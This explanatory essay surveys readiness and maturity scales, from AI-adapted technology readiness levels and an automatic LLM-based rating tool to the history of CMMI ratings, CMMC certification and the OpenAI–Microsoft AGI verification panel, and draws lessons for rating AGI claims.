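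OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning works poorly with the model, even if each part works on its own. A rating of the model alone would not have predicted the difference of 37 percentage points, and neither would the average or minimum of the parts' ratings. ARC Prize had to run both combinations to find it. An AI developer could name the harness and settings whenever it claims a level and repeat the test when it changes them, much as NASA reassesses reused equipment.

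## Technology readiness levels rewritten for AI

NASA lowers the readiness level of a proven device when someone redesigns it or moves it to a new environment. A machine-learning system can become unreliable without either change. Since about 2019, several groups of engineers and researchers have rewritten the scale to allow for this.

### Why the original scale fits AI poorly

Ordinary software does what programmers write in its code, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so bad examples make a bad product even if the code is flawless. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) treats this dependence on data as a main difference from other software, because developers also have to find, manage and monitor the data. An assessor who follows NASA's definitions exactly could examine the program and the test environment without asking where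 the training data came from.

In deep reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, performance can depend heavily on the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Two systems trained with the same code may therefore perform very differently, so one successful demonstration is weaker evidence of readiness than it would be for a valve or a mirror.

The inputs can also change after release, for example when a supplier alters a file format or customers start to behave differently. Lavin and colleagues describe a program that helps pathologists examine slides of brain tissue. They worried that pathologists would eventually use it mainly on the slides they found hardest, which are not representative of the slides it was trained on. A model used this way can make more mistakes without its confidence scores falling.

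NASA's approach of matching the test to the environment still makes sense for AI systems. Unlike a Mars lander, however, an AI system can change its environment by being deployed. Its input data can also change without anyone noticing for months, whereas engineers know when a spacecraft is going to a different planet.

### Ten levels with a review at each

Lavin and colleagues call their version Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). It has ten levels, from 0 to 9, and a project must pass a review to move from one level to the next.

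| Level | Main work | What the review covers, or who conducts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, First principles | Ideas and mathematics, often without data | The head of the research team |
| 1, Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers |
| 2, Proof of principle | Tests in simulations that resemble real conditions | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
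| 3, System development | Cleaner code that other people can use | Colleagues from engineering join the panel |
| 4, Proof of concept | Trials on real data for possible applications | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5, Capability | Handover from researchers to a product team | Draft product requirements |
| 6, Application development | Code good enough to release | Code quality and legal compliance |
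| 7, Integration | Connection to existing systems | Data pipelines and tests |
| 8, Flight-ready | Final tests, such as a trial run alongside the live system | Every requirement, with all stakeholders represented |
| 9, Deployment | Monitoring and updates | Repeated reviews at regular intervals |

Reviewers either pass the technology or list the tasks that remain. Because most of them are the developer's own colleagues, the reviews are better at keeping the company from rushing than at protecting its customers.

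The team records its progress on a TRL card and adds to it at each level. The card for the pathology program, at level 4, lists an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also lists the assumptions behind that figure. The images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the program for other diseases. A hospital with a different scanner can tell from the card that the accuracy figure may not apply to its images.

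Lavin and colleagues call a return to an earlier level a "switchback". In MLTRL, switchbacks are a normal part of development rather than a sign of failure. A team at level 2 may go back for more research, and reviewers may recommend a return at any stage. If developers change any component after deployment, the technology must go back to level 7 or lower.

### From an equation to solar panels

Lavin and Renard follow one Bayesian optimisation project through an earlier version of the same ten levels. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money, using the results so far to choose the next trial.

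At level 0 the researchers derived a new formula for making that choice. It could handle both settings that vary smoothly, such as an angle, and settings that come in steps, such as a number of parts. At level 1 they tried it on small problems with two variables. At level 2 they checked that it reliably reached an answer and wrote down formal requirements. At level 3 they rewrote the code so that others could use it.

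The team did not look for an application until level 4, when it considered drug molecules, website experiments and large simulations. At level 5 it chose the design of industrial equipment, and at level 6 it settled on a product that would set the arrangement and rotation of solar panels throughout the day. The team built a web application for internal use, connected it to data and other software at level 7, and showed a test version to its intended users at level 8. At level 9, data and comments from the working system led to new features, which started at level 6, and new research ideas, which started at level 3.

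According to the level 7 card, the program gave stable results in 98.8% of simulated scenarios, and the team assumed simple random variation in sunlight and almost perfect motors. Clouds and worn gears affect real panels, and Lavin and Renard report no measurement of extra energy from working panels. The card names S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as the product's owner and reviewer, so it is presumably an illustration and not the company's actual record. The example explains the process well, but it is weak evidence that the process produces better systems.

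### Readiness against generality

In *AI Watch*, a 2022 report from the European Commission's research centre, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues kept the nine TRLs and added a second dimension for how much a technology has to do. They argued that nobody can give "machine translation" a TRL without specifying this. A robot that vacuums floors is at TRL 9, but one that also picks up objects, cleans vertical surfaces and copes with pets is much further from the market.

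For each technology they defined a few levels of generality, each meant to include everything in the level below. They then looked for the highest TRL that any company or research team had reached at each level, and asked a panel of specialists to check the result. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear or the experts disagreed. Two of their technologies came out as follows:

| Technology | Level of generality | TRL in the 2022 report |
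|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1, Human translates with computer tools | 9 |
| | 2, Computer translates with human editing | 9 |
| | 3, Fully automatic, low quality | 9 |
| | 4, Fully automatic, high quality, restricted subjects | 1–3 |
| | 5, Fully automatic, high quality, any subject | 1 |
| Virtual assistants | 1, Set written questions on one subject | 9 |
| | 2, Spoken questions on many subjects | 7–9 |
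| | 3, Open-ended conversation, learning the user's routines and anticipating needs | 1–3 |

Level 3 translation had reached TRL 9, because people used products such as Google Translate and DeepL to get the gist of a text. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not think any program could replace a professional translator for complex documents, and found only early research on replacing one in restricted subjects. They called level 5 a utopia, since programs could not fully handle metaphor, humour or the fine differences between synonyms.

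Virtual assistants reached TRL 9 at level 1 with simple customer-service chatbots. At level 2, Siri, Alexa and their competitors were on sale, but companies were still testing many of their features, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave them a range of TRLs. At level 3, an assistant would have to discuss any topic with a professional and understand irony and meaningful pauses, which they considered a research problem.

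Throughout the report, the researchers found that high readiness went with narrow scope. This pattern is partly built into the method. If level 3 of scope includes everything in level 2, a technology can't be readier at level 3 than at level 2, so the line on the chart can only stay flat or fall. How steeply it falls is informative, but the researchers acknowledge that this depends on where they draw the levels.

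The translation levels also break the rule that each level should include the one below it. Level 4 covers fewer subjects than level 3 but demands better translations, so the drop from TRL 9 to TRL 1–3 reflects higher quality requirements, not greater breadth. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues knew that the levels mixed autonomy, quality and generality, but kept them because levels 4 and 5, which they found most interesting, differ in generality.

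These ratings predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Commercial chatbots now hold written and spoken conversations on almost any subject, so the conversational part of level 3 has moved from research to the market. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had expected this part to advance quickly because of investment in assistants. An assessor would have to judge separately how well today's products learn routines and anticipate needs. People also use the same chatbots to translate business documents, which makes a rating of TRL 1–3 for level 4 hard to defend, although wide use does not prove high quality. The report rated models that combine text with images and sound at TRL 3–5, and such models are now on general sale.

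This progress weakens the finding about narrow scope, because it came largely from one broad technology rather than from many narrow products that each grew a little wider. A defender of the finding could reply that a chatbot people can use for anything has been shown to work for only some of those uses. This is a fair point where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

### Minimum standards for defence

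Samuel Browne, Thomas Pike and Mark Bailey proposed an AI Readiness Level (AIRL) for national security in 2024. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that Browne and his colleagues had interviewed defence experts who considered the ordinary TRL ineffective for AI. Under their scheme, a system can advance only if it meets thresholds in five dimensions: alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In their case studies, commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as AIRL 1.

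Suppose a company has sold an image-recognition program for years. An army wants to use it but doesn't know which images it was trained on, hasn't decided who answers for its mistakes, and has taught nobody to question its results. The program works as well as ever for its civilian customers, but the army has little reason to rely on it.

A buyer who sees only a low score, such as AIRL 1, also can't tell whether the system has bad data, which may take years to fix, or lacks a governance plan, which an office could write in a month. Publishing the five results would solve this.

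### One scale from a written description

Vasquez and colleagues, at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional, also call their scale AIRL. It combines MLTRL with the European version of the TRLs and an older model of data readiness. They designed it so that a person or a language model could rate a project from a written description. A third group, which studied Italian firms, also calls its scale AIRL, so an AIRL rating means little unless it is clear which scale was used.

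The main part is a ladder of evidence:

| Unified AIRL | Evidence | Closest MLTRL level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, but no experiment | 0 |
| 2 | First experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Tests on benchmarks with defined measures | 2 |
| 4 | Components work together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data | 4 |
| 6 | Demonstration as part of a larger workflow | 5 |
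| 7 | Prototype in real use, such as a pilot | 6–7 |
| 8 | Complete system, verified and qualified or certified | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained use, with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

Plans don't count as evidence, and a project doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made model it uses. When the level is in doubt, the lower one applies.

Six dimensions can then cap the result: the specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. If the description reveals a deficiency in one of them, the cap is 6 or 4, depending on severity. Otherwise it is 9, which has no effect. A system in a regulated field can't exceed 7 unless the description says that it has certification. The level is the lowest of these numbers:

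level = min(evidence level, six caps, regulatory cap)

For example, a hospital program with evidence for level 8 but no certification is at level 7. If, according to its description, the developer may also have had no right to use the patients' records, the program drops to level 4, however good its test results are.

Vasquez and colleagues also rate a project at the generality it claims for itself. If a developer has tested a fruit detector on one farm's tomatoes but claims that it works for any crop, the rating depends on how well those tests support the broader claim. It will usually be lower than if the developer had claimed only to detect tomatoes on that farm. This rule reduces the two-dimensional charts of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues to a single number, but the number is meaningless to anyone who hasn't read the claim.

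### Testing the automatic classifier

RAIL is a program that applies these rules. One language-model agent finds the strongest evidence in a description, and six others each look for problems in one dimension. An agent must quote the passage that justifies a cap. Ordinary code then takes the minimum, and a "chief expert" agent can only confirm or lower the level.

Vasquez and colleagues tried RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses, all in robotics or computer vision. They compared it with a single prompt to the same model, Qwen3 32B, using each of three scales:

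| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| TRL as adapted by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, single prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AIRL, single prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AIRL, RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The second method put six of the ten theses at level 7, a prototype in real use. For one of the six, the student had reconstructed a single object with a real stereo camera. The model's output included the caveat that one object was very little evidence, but the rating stayed at level 7. It is unlikely that most student projects are close to deployment, so these ratings are probably too high.

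RAIL's ratings differed from those of the single AIRL prompt on only two theses, by one level each. In one, on detecting tomatoes, the data-quality agent found a sentence the single prompt had missed, stating that the validation data were unbalanced between classes, and this lowered the rating from 5 to 4. RAIL took about six times as long, 131 seconds per thesis against 22.

The test had no expert ratings for comparison, so it can't show which method was most accurate. Vasquez and colleagues also ran one model with one random seed, and two differences of one level could be due to chance. They cite an earlier assistant, by Betancourt and colleagues, whose ratings were compared with experts' ratings. It matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on another three.

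One RAIL result also reached a plausible level by accident. The evidence agent proposed level 7 for a thesis whose model was available on a public server, which is not the same as a pilot with real users. A cap reduced the final rating to 4. Without the cap, the chief expert would have had to catch the error, but the chief expert did not lower any rating in the cases that Vasquez and colleagues examined.

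RAIL's most serious weakness is that it sets no cap for a dimension the description doesn't mention, because Vasquez and colleagues didn't want the model to invent problems. The tomato thesis lost a level because its author was honest about the data, but it would have kept its 5 if the author had never checked the data's balance. The Navy's submarine assessment had the same flaw, since an unlisted technology could not lower the rating. A buyer could fix this by requiring a statement on all six dimensions and refusing to rate a description that leaves one out.

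### Use by funders and developers

The European Commission uses the ordinary nine-level readiness scale in funding, which it adapted slightly for its Horizon 2020 research programme. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when a call for proposals demands a particular TRL, researchers may choose one convenient domain and solve an easier problem. Their charts would show this, but their report carries a notice that it does not represent Commission policy.

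MLTRL came out of industry. Lavin and Renard worked at a company called Augustus Intelligence and presented the scale as a proven process. Staff of Microsoft, Nvidia and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory helped write the later paper, but that doesn't mean their employers have adopted the scale.

### What an AGI ladder could take from these scales

The generality rule would transfer most easily. A developer with excellent results in programming and mathematics could claim a high level for those two fields, but if it claimed a general level, assessors would ask what the results show about the whole range of cognitive tasks. A chart in the style of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would add steps between the narrow and general columns of the Google DeepMind table.

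Morris and colleagues also left open what share of tasks a system must pass. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 99% before a benchmark score can support a TRL. They argue that a face recognition system that scores 70% may make most of its errors on one kind of picture, such as noisy ones, and be useless on those pictures.

MLTRL's switchbacks, which return a system to an earlier level, would suit an industry that replaces its models every few months. A deployed system would go back to integration tests whenever it got a new model or harness.

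However, all these scales rate a specified application. From level 4, MLTRL reviewers need real data for a particular use, and at later levels they need users and product requirements. They could rate GPT-6 Astra as a tool for checking leases, but a general system may have no single application to rate. A developer could rate a thousand applications separately, but the scales have no suitable rule for combining the results. The minimum rule, which works well for the parts of one product, would give the system the level of its worst application.

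## How CMMI ratings became a sales credential

The CMM grew out of the US Air Force's trouble choosing software contractors in the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University won a bid to create the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which was meant to help the Air Force choose better. In 1986 the institute hired Watts Humphrey, who had run software development at IBM.

*Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for *CIO* magazine, reports that Humphrey thought the Air Force was working on the wrong problem. Its projects were in trouble no matter who did them, so he wanted to improve how contractors worked. According to IBM's *A Brief History of the CMM*, he had already adopted a grid for this purpose from Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. The grid describes five stages in a company's use of quality practices.

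The first version, in 1987, was a questionnaire. Jesse Martak, who headed a development group at the defence contractor Westinghouse, told Koch that it was easy to cram for. For the 1991 model, the institute therefore trained and authorised lead appraisers to check on site that companies did what they claimed. Martak warned his managers that they could no longer fake it if the appraiser was good.

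The model now had two purposes, to help buyers choose contractors and to help contractors improve. These purposes conflict because a company seeking a contract has good reason to hide its worst projects from an appraiser, even though those are the projects it should show in order to improve.

### What each level requires

To reach a level, an organisation has to satisfy every process area assigned to that level and the levels below it. In the version of CMMI in use in 2005, the areas were roughly these:

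| Level | What the organisation adds | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Initial | Nothing | – |
| 2, Managed | Seven areas, including planning, monitoring, requirements and control of versions | A project plan, and records of how the manager compared progress with it |
| 3, Defined | Shared methods for design, testing, training and risk management, among others | A company-wide test procedure, and signs that projects follow it |
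| 4, Quantitatively managed | Statistics on how the processes normally perform, and their use in running projects | The usual range of defects per thousand lines of code, and what a manager did when a project fell outside it |
| 5, Optimizing | Analysis of the causes of problems, and planned improvements | A study that traces a common defect to its source, with figures from before and after the fix |

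No level sets a maximum number of defects. A company whose code is full of errors could in principle reach level 5 by counting them, investigating their causes and reducing their number. Jay Douglass, the SEI's director of business development, told Koch that a level 5 organisation might still produce garbage.

### How an appraisal works

The company first decides which part of itself to submit for appraisal. The Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005) defines the appraised "organization" as the entire company, one business unit or the units behind a single product line. Of the organizations that reported their size, 38.5% had 100 employees or fewer in the appraised part.

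The appraisal then covers a sample of projects that is meant to be representative, which Koch puts at 10% to 30% of the total. By the end of 2004 the SEI had received reports of 630 CMMI appraisals covering 2,339 projects, an average of fewer than four each.

In the CMM appraisals that Koch describes, a lead appraiser headed a team of three to seven of the company's own employees. The team spent one to three weeks looking for proof that projects followed the required practices and interviewing managers and developers in confidence. The employees on the team had to report their colleagues' failings to an employer who wanted a certain result. David Constant, a lead appraiser, once found that managers had coached every developer on what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee just before the interview. He said the company would have earned its level anyway because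 it was very good.

Finally, the lead appraiser wrote a report of findings and filed records with the SEI, which kept them confidential. The company could announce its level without showing anyone the report, and the rating never expired. The lead appraiser could even be a member of the company's own staff.

An assessment cost about $100,000, and building the processes needed for a high level cost many times more. The average company took seven years to get from level 1 to level 5.

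### Level 5 as an entry ticket

By 2004 the Department of Defense and many other US agencies required bidders to have at least a level 3 rating. Private companies that sent work abroad often looked for level 5. Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life, told Koch that level 5 had once set a supplier apart but was now "a condition of getting into the game".

The rating mattered most in India, where suppliers sold to clients who could not easily visit, check references or judge the work in advance. *Why “India Inside” Spells Quality* (2003) dates the movement's real start to 1994, when Motorola's software centre in Bangalore became the second level 5 unit in the world. An undated Dataquest interview, *‘Everybody wants to know India’s magic formula’*, puts 14 of the 24 organisations at that level in India. By October 2003, India had 60 of the 80 level 5 centres.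 *To CMM or Not to CMM?* (Gao and Gopal, 2007) cites another count from 2003, of 50 firms out of 70. The two counts may differ because one firm can own several centres.

The SEI's figures for CMMI, which it collected separately from those for the older model, covered 567 organisations at the end of 2004. About 116 were at level 5, including 76 outside the United States, and only about 25 were at level 4. Level 5 adds just two process areas to level 4 and is much easier to sell, so few companies had a reason to stop at level 4.

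### One unit's rating, the whole company's advertisement

Douglass assured Koch that no company would claim a level for its entire organisation. Koch searched a news database and found four companies that advertised "enterprise CMM 5": Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar. They did not say where the appraisals took place or how many projects the appraisals covered. Every services company Koch interviewed also claimed its level for the whole company, although appraisers had looked at only 10% to 30% of its projects.

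The companies argued that an organisation must have a common process from level 3 upwards, so if the sampled projects follow it at level 5, the others presumably do too. Koch answered that suppliers were changing too fast for that inference to hold. Some Indian companies were adding as many as 50 to 60 developers a week. A supplier could also have changed the common process since the appraisal, or bought firms that nobody had appraised.

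The choice of projects and business units matters more than the size of the sample, which some of the people Koch interviewed objected to. A random 10% of a large company's projects would be quite good evidence about the rest, but a hand-picked 30% might not be, because the managers who propose the projects know which ones are in trouble. No sample can support a claim about a business unit that the company left out of the appraisal.

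Some companies also committed outright fraud. An appraiser described a meeting where an executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. In 2003 an offshore supplier told a Chicago company that it was at level 4, though nobody had appraised it. These are anecdotes, one from an anonymous source, and the SEI did not monitor companies' claims, so nobody knows how common such cases were.

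Buyers could have done more to protect themselves. The head of ICICI Infotech, an Indian supplier that claimed level 5, said that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof. Presson (2004), in *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO*, doubted that a company producing garbage could sustain real level 5 work, which is hard and expensive. He put much of the blame on buyers, arguing that those who demanded a number without understanding it got what they deserved. This is partly fair, but buyers who asked for proof could not check the supplier's answer with the SEI.

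### Whether the model improves software

The best-known critic, the software tester James Bach, argued in 1994 that the CMM valued process for its own sake and neglected the people who do the work. He pointed out that successful companies such as Microsoft and Apple did not manage their requirements formally enough for level 2, so they would probably have been rated level 1, the same as companies in chaos. He also feared that managers would pursue the next level instead of better software.

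In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis, who had helped write the model, called Bach's article a philippic but admitted that he had shared some of the same misconceptions when he first read Humphrey. Microsoft is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it sold finished products to a mass market, whereas the CMM was for contractors who promise one customer a particular system by a particular date. Microsoft does show that a low level doesn't prove software is bad. Bach (1997) later introduced readers to a consultant he admired, Judy Bamberger, who used the CMM with her clients but ignored its levels and ratings. In a preface he later added to the 1994 article on his website, Satisfice, Bach wrote that the few good CMM consultants he had met succeeded despite the model.

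There is evidence that the practices help. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products developed with more mature processes had higher quality. Those processes took extra effort, but higher quality saved even more effort on repairs, so the products took less work overall and were delivered faster. Because all 30 products came from one firm, Harter and colleagues could not show whether a buyer comparing two suppliers should prefer the one with the higher level.

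James Herbsleb and his colleagues studied improvement programmes in 14 companies. The median company raised productivity by 35% a year and had 39% fewer problems reported after release. Productivity gains ranged from 9% to 67% a year. Companies whose programmes failed had little reason to share their data.

Agrawal and Chari examined 37 projects at level 5 in four organisations. Most of the factors that earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and delivery time mattered less there, as one would hope with a well-controlled process. But they had no projects at lower levels for comparison.

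Reasoning, a company that inspects code automatically, studied 89 applications and found no average difference in defects between companies that claimed a CMM level and companies that did not. Those claiming level 5 had the most defects. When Reasoning sent the code back for repair, only the CMM companies' code improved. But the companies had reported their own levels, so some of the "level 5" code may have come from companies or units that had never earned the rating.

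A company that really adopts these practices will probably work better, but it is much less clear that a buyer can tell a good supplier from a bad one by its level. Rick Harris, who managed application development at General Motors' OnStar division, hired a level 5 supplier and found that his own staff had to teach one of the supplier's managers how to write a test plan.

### What a rating was worth to the seller

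Gao and Gopal followed 66 Indian suppliers from 1997 to 2002 that together had about 65% of the country's IT services exports. Firms that already had lower costs and higher exports were more likely to seek level 3, so simply comparing rated and unrated firms would have exaggerated the benefit. Gao and Gopal therefore also compared each firm before and after it reached level 3, allowing for changes in its size and competition.

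Their most cautious estimate of the effect on exports is a coefficient of 0.235, which they interpret as about 1.25 million rupees of extra revenue. That would be trivial for firms that exported 1,854 million rupees on average, and the interpretation is probably a mistake. The results make sense only if the model uses the logarithm of exports, in which case 0.235 means about 26% more exports. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A larger sample that lacks cost data gives 0.368, or about 44% more exports.

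The extra growth came in the first year after certification, with no clear further gain in the second. Operating costs fell by 4 to 7 percentage points of sales, but this effect disappeared when Gao and Gopal checked for unmeasured differences between firms that could explain both their ratings and their results. That check covered only 38 firms. The increase in exports was still present in the same check.

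A single jump in sales soon after the announcement more likely reflects customers reacting to a credential than a gradual improvement in the work. Gao and Gopal concede that they could not measure quality, so better software may explain part of the jump. They also treated a firm's first certified site as representative of the whole firm, reasoning that new sites usually copy its processes, and the advertisers relied on much the same assumption.

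Gao, Gopal and Agarwal (2010), in *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, found that Indian suppliers gained more exports from certification when few of their competitors had it. Suppliers also gained more if they offered varied services or were located away from other software firms, presumably because clients found them harder to judge by other means. Certification may also have a drawback. *The link between vendor certification and growth in IT outsourcing* (2019), a study of 120 Indian suppliers, reports that certification directly helped growth but reduced innovation, which held growth back.

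### Reforms and the present administration

The move to CMMI brought tighter rules. Appraisers needed more training, and the SEI began to review every appraisal for irregularities. Lead appraisers had to file a disclosure statement naming the projects and parts of the organisation they had examined, but the company did not have to publish it. The SEI still refused to act as a regulator, and in 2005 it stated that neither it nor anyone else was a "certifying authority" for the results. This had little effect on how people talked about "certified" companies.

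Later rules dealt with several of Koch's complaints. A rating from a full appraisal now lasts three years, and a public website lists results if the company agrees. Under the current method, the administrator's software picks the sample of projects at random, so the company can no longer nominate its best ones, though it still chooses which unit to put forward.

Carnegie Mellon moved the model to a separate body, the CMMI Institute. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and managers, bought the institute in 2016. ISACA owns the model, authorises partner firms to carry out appraisals, and audits their work. Some partners, such as the consultancy QAI, sell both training and appraisals.

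Official data now come from the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026). Partners carried out 5,120 appraisals in 2025, of which 75% were for level 3, 24% (about 1,230) were for level 5, and 1% were for levels 1, 2 and 4 combined. The CMMI Institute describes levels 3 and 5 as the "most widely chosen". Companies do choose the level they want in advance, and hardly any pay to learn that they are at level 1.

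India, which once dominated, had 6.8% of the appraised units, compared with 79.4% for China and 9.5% for the United States. According to the CMMI Institute, appraisals fell in the United States mainly because federal contracting was disrupted. That disruption would have mattered much less if American companies wanted ratings chiefly to improve.

The CMMI Institute also reports that companies achieved 88% of their performance goals and would soon achieve another 4%. Appraisal teams corroborated the results. But the companies chose the goals themselves, and without similar figures for companies that don't use CMMI, we can't tell how much the model contributed. The CMMI Institute also tells companies that a level can "prove a depth of quality" to customers, a much stronger claim than the SEI was willing to make in 2005.

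In 2026 the CMMI Institute added a model for AI, which ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* presents as a way to govern an organisation's use of the technology. Unlike an AGI ladder, it rates how an organisation uses AI rather than how capable the AI is. A bank that uses a weak chatbot carefully could therefore earn a higher level than the developer of a superhuman system.

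### Choosing the unit in an AGI claim

Most of the companies in Koch's article could mislead customers without bribing anyone, even when an appraiser examined a unit honestly and awarded the correct level. They chose which unit was appraised and then advertised the result under their own names.

An AI developer would find this even easier. Suppose it offers a large model for businesses, a smaller one for subscribers and a very small free one, all under the same brand. It asks an independent appraiser to test the large model at its most expensive setting, and the model earns the Expert level on the Google DeepMind scale. The developer then advertises "Expert-level AI", although most of its users have the free model, which nobody has tested. A more honest or skilful appraiser would not solve the problem, because the appraiser has done nothing wrong.

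The developer could defend itself as the Indian suppliers did, by saying that all three models come from the same training methods. That would justify expecting some similarity, but not the same level, since the small model exists because it does less and costs less to run.

Borrowing from CMMI's reforms could be part of the remedy. The appraiser, rather than the developer, could publish which model earned the level and draw test tasks at random from a pool the developer doesn't control. But a three-year rating would be no use for models that developers replace within months.

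A developer could still submit only its best system for assessment. Margo Visitacion, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Koch that if a software supplier claimed level 5 for the whole company, she would want everyone on her own project to have gone through the assessment. A hospital buying an AI system could likewise require in the contract that the level apply to the version its doctors will use.

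## Who decides which level has been reached

Outside appraisers award CMMI levels, but on most other engineering ladders people rate their own work, and someone else may check it.

| Rating | Who makes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| TRL at NASA | The project's own engineers | Reviewers from outside the project |
| TRL in a major US weapon programme | The programme's managers and the experts they choose | Senior officials of the Department of Defense |
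| SAE driving level | The manufacturer | Nobody, under J3016 itself |
| CMMI level | An appraiser from an authorised firm | ISACA, which audits the firms |

The engineers on a NASA project know best what they have tested, but they also want their mission to fly. NASA therefore has a board of people who don't work on the project review its technology, cost and schedule before each major decision. The board sees mostly what the project team shows it, though its members know enough to ask for a missing test.

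Since 2006, Congress has required the official who approves a major weapons programme to certify that its technology is ready, as a firmer check on such programmes. That official is independent of the programme but not of the Department of Defense, which wants the weapon. GAO found the omissions in the Columbia-class assessment because it could demand the Navy's documents and was not responsible for delivering the submarine.

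Carmakers have the most freedom to choose their own level, because a feature's SAE level depends on what its designers intend it to do. An outsider can test whether a car stays in its lane but has to ask the manufacturer what it intended. Even authorities that must approve a vehicle before sale do not assign its SAE level.

### How the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word for it

The US Department of Defense has recently moved from self-rating towards outside assessment in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers companies that hold the department's non-public information. From the end of 2017, contracts required companies holding the more sensitive kind of information to meet 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in, and the companies vouched for their own compliance.

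In 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. A year later the Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

A later case shows how inaccurate a company's own score could be. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

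The Department published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, with help from the Software Engineering Institute. It had five levels, and every contractor would have needed an outside assessment. After complaints about the cost, the Department cut the scheme to three levels in 2021 and let many companies go back to assessing themselves:

- At level 1, a company checks itself against 15 basic requirements every year.
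- At level 2, it must meet all 110 requirements. An accredited outside firm assesses it every three years, or it assesses itself if the information is less sensitive.
- At level 3, it must meet 24 more requirements, and the Department's own assessors examine it.

The Department is introducing these requirements into new contracts in four phases:

| Phase | Scheduled start | What the Department adds |
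|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment at level 2 |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government assessment at level 3 |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | All remaining contracts to which the scheme applies |

On this schedule, contractors will routinely need an outside assessment from late 2026 to win contracts that involve sensitive information. The contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, so it could look for a lenient one. But an assessor may not examine a company that it has advised in the previous three years, and the Department can repeat an assessment itself. A senior executive must also confirm every year that the company still meets the requirements, and a false statement exposes the company to legal claims.

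Nearly six years passed between the first version of CMMC and the first contracts under the present rules. If AGI assessment took as long to organise, the first appraisers would be testing systems that did not exist when the scheme's designers began work. CMMC assessors also work through a fixed list of requirements and can look for evidence of each, an advantage that no AGI ladder offers yet.

### A panel to verify AGI

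Morris and colleagues don't say who should decide which level a system has reached. The question became more pressing between OpenAI and Microsoft because money depended on the answer. OpenAI's own board had the power to decide whether the company had attained AGI, so OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off from new systems by announcing that it had.

The two companies changed this in an agreement they announced on October 28, 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Several terms depended on the panel:

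- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models built after AGI.

The announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or which definition they would apply. Under OpenAI's public definition, they would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work" and how to test for it, while billions of dollars depended on their verdict. The news site *The Information* had reported in 2024 that an earlier contract tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which is a strange definition of intelligence but one that could be checked against financial accounts.

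In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now have a total cap and continue until 2030 regardless of its technology's progress. This change removed the main financial reason to convene the panel. It also suggests that both companies preferred a fixed date to a threshold that someone would have to judge.

### Audits and certificates

Burnell and colleagues want an independent auditor to check the tasks behind their cognitive profiles as well as the results, because otherwise a developer whose system scored poorly on memory could argue for an easier memory test. They don't name an auditor. Their employer, Google DeepMind, also develops AI systems and is funding new tests through Google's platform, so a competitor might reasonably want someone else to control the test questions.

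Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. A developer would submit an "autonomy case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that its agent belongs at a certain level, given the agent's model, tools and operating setting. The outside body would examine the case and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would need an update if the agent or its setting changed substantially.

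Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by the least user involvement it needs to meet a set standard. Suppose a travel-booking agent books 95% of trips correctly when the user approves each payment, but only 80% when it works alone. If the standard is 90%, the user has to remain an approver. This is easier for an appraiser than awarding a general AGI level, because the task and the pass mark are definite. But a company that sells one agent to a thousand customers may need many certificates, since each customer could connect it to different tools.

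### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

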